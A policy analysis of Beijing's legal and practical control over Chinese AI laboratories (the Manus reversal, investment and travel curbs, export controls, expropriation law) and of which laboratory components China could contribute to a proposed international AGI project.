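Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025. The Chinese government began an investigation in January 2026 and barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, from leaving China, although he was by then a vice president of Meta (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *China Bulletin*, 2026).

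On 27 April 2026, an office under the NDRC, China's main planning body, prohibited the purchase of Manus. It relied on 2020 rules for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment. The office objected that Manus had moved its core team, research, training data and intellectual property to Singapore to escape Chinese oversight.

This was the first prohibition under those rules that China had made public, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The company was legally foreign, so the reviewers based their authority on where its technology came from, how the intellectual property had left China and where its engineers had done their earlier work. On that reasoning, almost any start-up that begins in Beijing remains under the NDRC's authority after it moves abroad.

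To comply, Meta had to give up control, get its money back and destroy the data and technology it had received. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission doubted in May that Beijing could enforce all of this, because Meta had already built Manus into some of its tools. But Meta stood to lose advertising sales to Chinese companies, which came to $18 billion in 2024, about nine times the price of Manus.

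Meta had insisted the deal was legal, but on 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again. It wrote that it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). It told affected users to back up their data by 23 August, because it would delete what they had created since the sale. Zhang (2026), in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, called the split a rare unwinding of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

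Manus's founders were back in charge by September, but it was unclear who would own the company, and Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

### The order on American capital

The NDRC had started warning other companies before it ruled on Manus. Over several weeks, the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American money without clearance, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Officials ordered another developer, MiroMind, not to move abroad.

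The government has not published the instruction on American money, which goes further than the written law. The 2020 rules mostly cover investors who gain actual control of a company in an important field, and a venture firm buying 3% of Moonshot would not normally gain such control. A company could in theory challenge the instruction, but a start-up that hopes to list its shares has strong reasons not to.

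Moonshot seems to have complied with the instruction, since the main investors named in its May 2026 round were all Chinese. But complying was easy because Chinese investors were offering more money than the company wanted, and American rules had already made it difficult for Americans to invest. The instruction covers only capital, so Moonshot could still negotiate with American cloud companies about hosting Kimi.

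### Moonshot's move onshore

Moonshot had to replace its Cayman parent with a Chinese company to meet the conditions for filing in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

The government's power here comes from its control over listings. Since March 2023, Chinese companies have had to file with the national securities regulator before listing in Hong Kong or abroad, even through a Cayman parent. The regulator can delay a listing by not accepting the filing. Ruberry reported that Moonshot has considered listing in Shanghai, partly because of the long queue in Hong Kong. A Shanghai listing would need the Shanghai exchange's approval as well.

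Moving onshore makes it much easier for Beijing to stop a sale like that of Manus, which it spent seven months undoing. Shares in a Cayman company can change hands abroad without any new entry in the Chinese register. Once Moonshot's investors have exchanged their Cayman shares for shares in a Chinese company, a foreign buyer will have to deal with Chinese authorities to complete a purchase.

A company that has already listed, or doesn't want to, has less reason to restructure. Alibaba and Tencent still have their Cayman parents.

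### Travel limits on AI staff

Chinese law has long allowed the government to stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might endanger national security. Nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned enterprises already needed permission to travel, and in 2026 the government extended such limits to private AI companies.

Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026). State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Pandey reported in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* that the rules also cover people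 who break the technology export rules, and that analysts worry about how broad they are.

Later that month, officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for a short holiday. Officials expect to add more names to the list, but they have not said how many people are on it.

A researcher kept in China by a travel limit can still quit their job, whether to move from DeepSeek to ByteDance or to stop working. Young researchers who are not yet on any list can still leave the country, and Bloomberg expects the policy to make ambitious researchers choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, InternetUA reported.

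### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft of new export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would revise a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they may export only with a licence. The catalogue's July 2025 edition, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, added methods for making batteries.

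The Chinese government has used this catalogue in an AI dispute before. In August 2020, President Trump ordered an end to dealings with ByteDance, which pressured the company to sell TikTok. Three weeks later, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the commerce ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. A buyer of TikTok would have wanted its recommendation algorithm, so Beijing gained a say over the sale without owning any part of ByteDance's parent.

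The 2026 draft is strictest on government and military work. It would prohibit exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve the armed forces, central government business or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting the designs of some advanced AI chips would require a licence. A laboratory that builds agents for a ministry might therefore be allowed to export its chatbot but not the core technology of those agents.

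The controls would apply to companies that deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners who use it through a website, app or API. They would also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek's published models would therefore fall outside the controls, and anyone abroad could keep running them. The training data and code that DeepSeek has not released may not be exempt.

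The controls' effect on unreleased models is less clear. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, so the first release of a restricted model may still need a licence. In July officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls would slow them down and make it harder to win users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

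Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Since 16 October, exporters have already had to register some transfers.

### What the law lets the state take

The state could in principle take a laboratory from its owners. Chinese law distinguishes expropriation (征收), which transfers ownership permanently, from requisition (征用), which gives the state temporary use.

| Law | What the state may take | Conditions | Compensation |
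|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 13 | Citizens' private property | In the public interest and according to law | Required, but the article sets no amount |
| Civil Code | Land, buildings and movable property | Expropriation of land and buildings in the public interest; requisition in emergencies such as epidemics | Fair and reasonable; requisitioned property goes back after use |
| Foreign Investment Law, Article 20 | Foreign investors' holdings | Only in special circumstances, in the public interest | Prompt and fair; the implementing rules set it at market value |
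| National Defence Mobilisation Law | Civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials | After the national legislature's standing committee orders mobilisation, if reserves are not enough | The property goes back after use, and the state pays for loss or damage |

China's detailed procedures for expropriation are mainly for land and houses, and no law sets out how to take over an AI company. Only the national legislature or its standing committee can make laws on taking private property, but the standing committee could pass one for AI companies in a few weeks, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to stop it. The lack of a law is therefore a small obstacle for a determined leadership.

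Compensation is a larger obstacle. DeepSeek was worth about 605 billion yuan after its October round, ten times the capital of the national AI fund. The state could pay less than the market price, but doing so would frighten the investors that every other Chinese laboratory depends on.

The Foreign Investment Law also protects some companies by forbidding officials from using administrative pressure to force foreign investors and the companies they fund to hand over technology. Alibaba owns most of its Chinese businesses through a Cayman parent, so an official who simply told Alibaba to give away Qwen's unpublished code might be breaking this rule. Foreign companies have long complained that such protections are weak in practice.

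The mobilisation law goes furthest, because it covers people as well as property. The government can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for work such as war relief or support for military operations. It could requisition a data centre and perhaps call up the engineers who run it. But the law is meant for threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security, so it would be strange to invoke it over an international research project in peacetime.

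The state also took over the management of Anbang, a large, troubled private insurer, which the insurance regulator ran for two years from February 2018. The regulator could do this because insurance law allows it to step in when an insurer may be unable to pay its customers, but no equivalent law covers AI laboratories.

### Forbidding work and compelling it

Most of these instruments prevent companies or people from doing something. Officials can block a sale, keep a chatbot off the market or refuse an exit permit. They can also easily check whether a company has obeyed, for example by checking whether Meta owns Manus.

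Some positive orders are just as easy to check. If officials told Moonshot to hand over a copy of a trained model, or to reserve 10,000 chips for a state project, they would soon know whether it had done so.

They would have far more trouble making a team produce a better model next year. The work involves many decisions about data and experiments, and outsiders can't tell which ideas a researcher has withheld. Economists call this a problem of hidden effort.

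Suppose a hard-working team has a 60% chance of producing a leading model within a year, and a team that makes little effort has a 30% chance. If an official initially considers both kinds of team equally likely and the project fails, the probability that the team made little effort rises from 50% to only about 64%, or 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4). If the official punishes every failure, 40% of hard-working teams will be punished, and good researchers will avoid such projects if they can.

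One counterexample is the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, whom the Soviet Union arrested in 1937 and who designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while a prisoner. Officials overseeing AI can also compare a team's model with its rivals on public tests, an advantage Tupolev's jailers lacked. But those tests reveal a weak model only after the team has spent the money, and they don't show why it is weak. Tupolev also had a patriotic reason to build bombers as war approached, while a researcher at Moonshot might see much less reason to help build a model that foreign governments would share.

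Beijing can instead try to persuade the staff with money, chips and prestige. Many Chinese researchers would probably be proud to represent their country in an international project. Their cooperation would then depend on the terms of the offer, as it would in any other country.

### Alibaba after 2020

Alibaba is a good test of this distinction because few private companies have faced as much official pressure. After regulators stopped Ant Group's listing and fined Alibaba, the company and its founder, Jack Ma, made concessions that officials could check. Alibaba stopped making merchants sell only on its platforms. In 2021 it promised 100 billion yuan for "common prosperity", Xi's campaign against inequality. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

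The pressure hurt Alibaba, as did competition from the shopping company Pinduoduo and China's pandemic lockdowns. Its New York shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Alibaba released its first Qwen model in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. It announced its largest AI investment plan, at least 380 billion yuan over three years, in February 2025, a week after Xi had met Ma and other business leaders in public.

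The crackdown probably did not cause Alibaba to put less effort into squeezing merchants and more into chips and models, though the government wanted that shift and an official could credit the crackdown for it. Alibaba made its big push into AI after the pressure had eased and OpenAI had shown how much such models could earn. The memory of 2020 may still make Alibaba's managers quicker to agree when officials ask for something.

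### Manus after the ban

Manus is the best-known case of a Chinese AI company trying to escape official control. Beijing undid its sale to Meta, but the founders still run Manus from Singapore and describe it as an "independent agent lab" with users around the world. Nothing public suggests that officials now decide what it builds. The order could not restore the Chinese jobs Manus had cut or erase what its engineers had learned during their months at Meta.

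Beijing has announced no order against three other companies that left China. HeyGen, which makes AI videos, moved to Los Angeles, and Tabcut and Wiz.ai moved to Singapore. All three left before the Manus case made such moves a national security issue, and none had made a deal like Manus's $2 billion sale to an American technology giant.

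## Which laboratories Beijing could contribute to an international project

Published designs for an international AI project differ widely in what they would require of China. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the most demanding proposal. It would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek, and pool their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory, "OpenSeek". It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would get roughly equal computing power to run them. Goldstein and Salib chose a merger because a promise to share models would be hard to trust, since either country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one.

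Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a plan in which China would contribute money and limit its own AI training, but its laboratories would contribute hardly anything. AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and eight allies would found an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States led from 1964, and companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI would develop the AI under contract. Members would supply money, goods or services and would need the organisation's approval for any very large training run of their own. China could join, but not as a founder. Votes would depend on equity, and major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The founders would hold 67%, so China couldn't block a decision they agreed on, even if it bought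 the entire 23% on offer to later members.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Members would send experts and forbid large training runs everywhere else. The paper also mentions a looser version with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That version would suit China better because a Chinese laboratory could take part without moving.

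Other designs would require less from participants. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a joint safety project with its own computers and researchers. Developers would agree to give the project access to their models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI" in which countries share the cost of a large computing cluster.

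### China's own plans for cooperation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That summer, WAICO had not yet settled its leadership, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, which still needed two more of the three ratifications required for it to take effect.

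WAICO would not pool laboratories. Its agreement covers only civilian AI, according to an article-by-article reading by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help members build skills, align rules and standards, and encourage joint work on open-source software. A clause on scientific cooperation might one day cover a joint model, but nothing in the agreement obliges a member to contribute to one. China's most concrete offer so far is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, which Xi Jinping promised at the launch (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

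The voting rules also make Beijing unlikely to place a laboratory under WAICO. The council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum, and 18 votes could then carry a decision against China. Beijing could easily accept losing a vote about training places, but putting DeepSeek under such a council would be a real risk.

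Companies may donate to WAICO if the council approves, so Alibaba could give it cloud computing time. Beijing could use WAICO to distribute Chinese models and computing power to poorer countries, which fits the organisation's stated priorities far better than a joint laboratory does.

### What China has delivered to ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a useful precedent because its members contribute mostly in kind, by making finished parts at home and shipping them to France. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9% each.

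China's share includes the 31 feeders that carry electric current and liquid helium to the reactor's magnets. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Hefei made them and finished the last large components in 2025. Under a contract with the European Union's fusion agency, the same institute built a 400-tonne ring magnet that Europe had agreed to supply. A Chinese-led consortium also won a contract in 2019 to assemble part of the reactor's core. Judging by this record, China is a reliable supplier of hardware that is difficult to make.

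China joined ITER without giving it a laboratory. The Hefei institute still belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its engineers gained experience they can use at home. ITER's members share the intellectual property the project produces but can still run their own fusion programmes. China is building its own experimental reactor, BEST, in Hefei and plans to finish it in 2027, while ITER does not expect to begin research until 2034.

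This method is harder to apply to AI than to fusion. Engineers can test a feeder against its specification when it arrives, but nobody can write a specification for the ideas a research team will have next year. ITER's schedule has slipped by about nine years, while Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K3 and K3.1 Pro within a single year. A model that a government promised at the start of long negotiations would be out of date before they ended.

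### What a laboratory consists of

A government that offers a laboratory could mean any of six things, or several at once.

- The staff are the researchers and engineers. A government can second them, which means that they work for the project while keeping their old employer, or it can move them permanently.
- The model weights let anyone who has them run the model and train it further.
- The training code and data are what a team needs to build the model again or to build a better one. Records of failed experiments belong here too, because they save others from repeating the failures.
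- Computing power can come as chips that China ships abroad or as time on machines in China.
- Legal title is ownership of the company, or at least of its intellectual property. Without it, a project might later have to stop using a model because a shareholder sued.
- A promise not to run a rival programme commits China to stop certain work outside the project.

Beijing would gain little bargaining power by offering the published models of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba, because anyone can already download their weights. It could still offer unreleased models, including those of companies such as ByteDance that keep their strongest models private.

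How much the promise would restrict China depends on where the project sets the limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the main training run took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2023, which would have forbidden this run. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ would allow a run 80 times as large. China could therefore accept Forethought's limit today without stopping a model like Kimi, although the limit would begin to constrain Chinese developers as training runs grew.

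Other members would also need to check that China was keeping the promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking chips, which would require inspectors to visit Chinese data centres, including those of companies outside the project.

### Whether Beijing can simply hand a laboratory over

The idea that Beijing can simply hand over its laboratories depends on five premises:

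1. Beijing has authority over the laboratories.
2. What it can transfer is what makes them valuable.
3. The team keeps working well afterwards.
4. Foreign partners may lawfully accept the contribution.
5. Beijing would want to make it.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five were true.

#### Authority

The first premise is the best supported, because Beijing has already given orders about Manus and Moonshot without owning either. A critic could object that those orders were prohibitions, and that no Chinese law sets out how to take over an AI company.

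The lack of a law matters little if the project doesn't need to own the laboratory. Officials could tell a company to license its code to the project and lend it 20 engineers, and the company would probably comply. To transfer legal ownership, Beijing would have to pay the owners, many of whom are foreign, or take their shares without payment and frighten off investors. Beijing could therefore contribute most of what a laboratory has, but its ability to contribute ownership is more limited.

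#### What would arrive

Beijing can most easily transfer a laboratory's files and machines, but much of a laboratory's value is in its researchers' judgement and, at a laboratory like Qwen, in its links to a larger business.

DeepSeek's unpublished training code, data and experimental records would still be valuable, because they could save a foreign team months of trial and error. Without updates from DeepSeek's team, however, they would lose value quickly, and might be worth a great deal after two months but little after a year. Partners that wanted lasting value would need the team, or at least a regular supply of its work.

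#### Whether the team would keep working

Officials already find it hard to compel good research, and a pooled project would give researchers new reasons to leave. Hausenloy and colleagues would require background checks, monitoring of scientists' private lives and contracts that stop them from doing similar work after they leave. A young researcher at Moonshot could avoid these conditions by taking a job at ByteDance.

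The location could also be a problem. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a neutral site, but Singapore is where Manus went to escape Chinese oversight. Beijing would also have to let researchers live there for years, when they now need its permission for even a short trip abroad. If it kept their families in China as a guarantee, many would probably refuse to go.

On the other hand, the project might be a better employer than the laboratory it replaced. Goldstein and Salib want theirs to offer the highest pay, the best colleagues and the most computing power. Chinese researchers who have worked for years with too few chips could find that very attractive. Liang Wenfeng cares above all about making DeepSeek's models more intelligent, so access to the best American chips might persuade him more easily than an order would. A team would probably keep working well if its leaders had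 chosen to join and the project paid its members for the shares they gave up. If Beijing had ordered the transfer, the best people would probably leave first, because they have the most other offers.

#### Whether partners may lawfully accept

American law is the main difficulty here, and it reaches beyond American partners because the rules follow American technology into other countries.

The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's work helped to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu's suppliers now need export licences, which officials will normally refuse. In November 2026 the government applied the same terms to Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia that it considered likely to divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

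The US Entity List restricts what people send to Zhipu but not what they receive from it. Published software is mostly exempt, so an American company can lawfully download and run GLM-5.2. A joint laboratory would still face licensing problems every day, because an American engineer showing a Zhipu colleague unpublished code for training models on Nvidia chips could count as an export that requires a licence.

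DeepSeek came close to joining Zhipu on the list. A panel of American agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A partner that built a project around DeepSeek would therefore run the risk that Washington later added the company to the list.

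American export rules complicate the use of both American and Chinese chips in a joint project. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms, so a pooled data centre under Chinese ownership could not buy them. China could supply Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them without permission might break American export rules. A partner that trained models in the data centre DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia would have to consider that risk.

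American investment rules that took effect in January 2025 also bar Americans from joint ventures with Chinese partners to develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimate above, Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly over this limit. If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged as private companies to build a more powerful model, they would need an exemption.

Moonshot poses another problem. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, which means training Kimi K3 on that model's answers. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he made the accusations in a post on X and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. *White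 House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

If Kratsios is right, a project that accepted Moonshot's training data might also accept material that Anthropic considers stolen. Even if he is wrong, American officials would hesitate to license cooperation with a company that the White House has publicly accused. The dispute put wider US-China cooperation on AI at risk, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

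A US government that wanted the project could remove most of these legal barriers itself, because the Commerce Department can issue licences and take companies off the Entity List. The barriers are a serious obstacle for a project without American support, such as one run by China and European countries that use Nvidia chips. A project under WAICO would have an extra difficulty, because its members include Iran, to which American rules forbid nearly all exports of advanced technology. Iran signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

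There is little sign of such political will. At a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

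#### Whether Beijing would want to

Xi speaks more warmly about cooperation than Trump does. In Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The two governments have also made some modest agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary said both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

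None of these agreements involves giving away technology, and the travel limits, the Manus order and the draft export controls are all meant to keep AI technology in China. Beijing is therefore unlikely to put a leading laboratory under partly foreign control. The controls also give Beijing a concession to offer in a deal, because it can agree to release technology it otherwise restricts, but it would want something large in return.

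Access to American chips and models might be a large enough incentive for Beijing to join an international project. Goldstein and Salib argue that coming second in an AI race could be disastrous for a country if war broke out, which gives the country that is behind a strong reason to pool resources. China's leading laboratories have far less money and computing power than their American rivals, so by this argument Beijing should be keener to join than Washington. For the same reason, the Americans would hesitate to share a lead.

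It also assumes that Beijing sees itself in a race to superintelligence. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) presents China's AI strategy as long-term economic development. A government with that aim would gain more from selling useful models to the countries in WAICO than from a joint superintelligence laboratory.

The history of Intelsat suggests how Beijing might respond to an American-led project. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977, when it had no communications satellites of its own to protect. Today China is closer to the Soviet position, with its own AI industry and a rival organisation in Shanghai.

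### Component by component

In the table, "easy" means that Beijing could arrange the transfer within months by an instruction or a routine payment. "Possible" means that Beijing could arrange it, but only with, for example, a large payment, the founder's consent or damage to the business. The judgements cover only what the Chinese side could deliver, not whether American law would allow the transfer or Beijing would want it. No government has publicly tried to contribute an AI laboratory, so every judgement is an inference from the laboratories' ownership, finances and legal position.

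| Laboratory | Staff | Weights | Training code and data | Computing power | Legal title | No rival programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State institutes | Possible: the state employs them, but they can resign | Easy: many are public | Easy: institutes may license their results | Possible: other users would have to wait | Possible: needs official approval or, at BAAI, the council's | Easy: the state pays for the work |
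| Zhipu and StepFun | Possible: staff would want payment for their shares | Easy: many are public | Possible: other shareholders would expect a fee | Unlikely: Zhipu can't meet its own customers' demand | Unlikely at Zhipu, where the founders can block a merger in most votes; possible at StepFun | Possible: would shrink their main business |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | Possible for a few; unlikely for a whole team with good offers elsewhere | Easy: many are public | Possible: at Moonshot, others may claim part of the data | Unlikely: Kimi's users already strain capacity | Unlikely: private investors expect large gains | Possible: investors would demand compensation |
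| DeepSeek | Possible: depends on Liang | Easy: its main models are public | Possible: Liang already publishes some methods | Possible: it has money for chips but wants them for itself | Unlikely: Liang has almost all the votes and the price is huge | Possible: one founder to persuade |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | Possible: large teams can spare some people | Easy for published models; possible for private ones | Unlikely for customer data; possible for code | Possible: they have large data centres and could rent out space | Unlikely: the laboratories are part of companies with many foreign owners | Unlikely: their other products depend on new models |

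Beijing could easily contribute model weights from nearly every laboratory, but transferring legal title would be hard for all the private ones. The private laboratories differ mainly in their computing power and in how many people Beijing would have to persuade. At DeepSeek, one person's consent would settle most questions. Alibaba's chief executive could quickly lend 50 engineers, but would need directors, shareholders and probably courts to accept the loss of Qwen.

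A ban on rival work scores better than might be expected for a start-up whose whole business is its models, because officials can enforce the ban through the supply of computing power. Enforcement would be harder at the large companies, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a forbidden general model.

### Three possible contributions

#### A state institute

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best candidate among the state institutes. It has no private shareholders to compensate, and its work on safety and testing would interest foreign partners. BAAI is a weaker candidate because its place on the US Entity List would complicate everyday work with Americans.

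A state institute would suit the joint safety project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, because that project needs researchers and access to models more than China's best model. Beijing could keep the institute in Shanghai and let it work with partners abroad, much as the Hefei institute works with ITER.

The state institutes build their best general models on those of private companies, so a partner would learn little from the Shanghai laboratory about how Chinese laboratories train a leading model from scratch. The offer also would not slow DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it would do nothing to end a race.

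#### Staff and computing power from several companies

If Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu each lent the project 20 researchers for two years, it would have 120 experienced people. Beijing could also add computing power by reserving 10,000 of the 100,000 Chinese-made cards in the cluster on the national supercomputing network.

Sending twenty people to the project would take about 7% of DeepSeek's staff of roughly 300 but would barely affect ByteDance. Every company would also be tempted to send people it could spare, and to tell them not to reveal its methods to the five competitors taking part. The project could reduce these problems by choosing researchers by name, letting them keep their company shares and giving each company early access to the results.

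The computers would stay in China, where officials could inspect them or switch them off. Foreign partners might accept this for tests on published models but would be unlikely to put their own unreleased models on these computers. They would also need to address the American warning about Huawei chips.

This arrangement is the closest to ITER, because each contributor supplies a defined part and keeps its own organisation. China has shown that it can manage such commitments over many years. The arrangement probably offers the best balance between what Beijing could deliver and what partners would find useful, although nobody has tried it.

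#### A whole leading laboratory

Goldstein and Salib's plan would require China to contribute a whole laboratory, because the plan depends on the joint laboratory being the best in the world. If China kept a better one at home, the United States would have little reason to trust the arrangement.

DeepSeek would be the least difficult laboratory to contribute. Liang could approve the transfer without winning over other shareholders, and a promise of enough advanced chips might interest him. Beijing or its partners would still have to settle with the outside investors, who reportedly paid about 136 billion yuan for their stakes in 2026. Moonshot would have to negotiate with Alibaba, Tencent and its newer backers while planning a stock market listing. Zhipu would need a shareholder vote, and it is on the US Entity List.

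Even if Liang were willing to take part, the Americans would still have reason for distrust. They could count the researchers who arrived and examine the code they brought, but they would also want to know what was running in DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. If Beijing refused to let inspectors in, they could not rule out that a second team was building a better model there.
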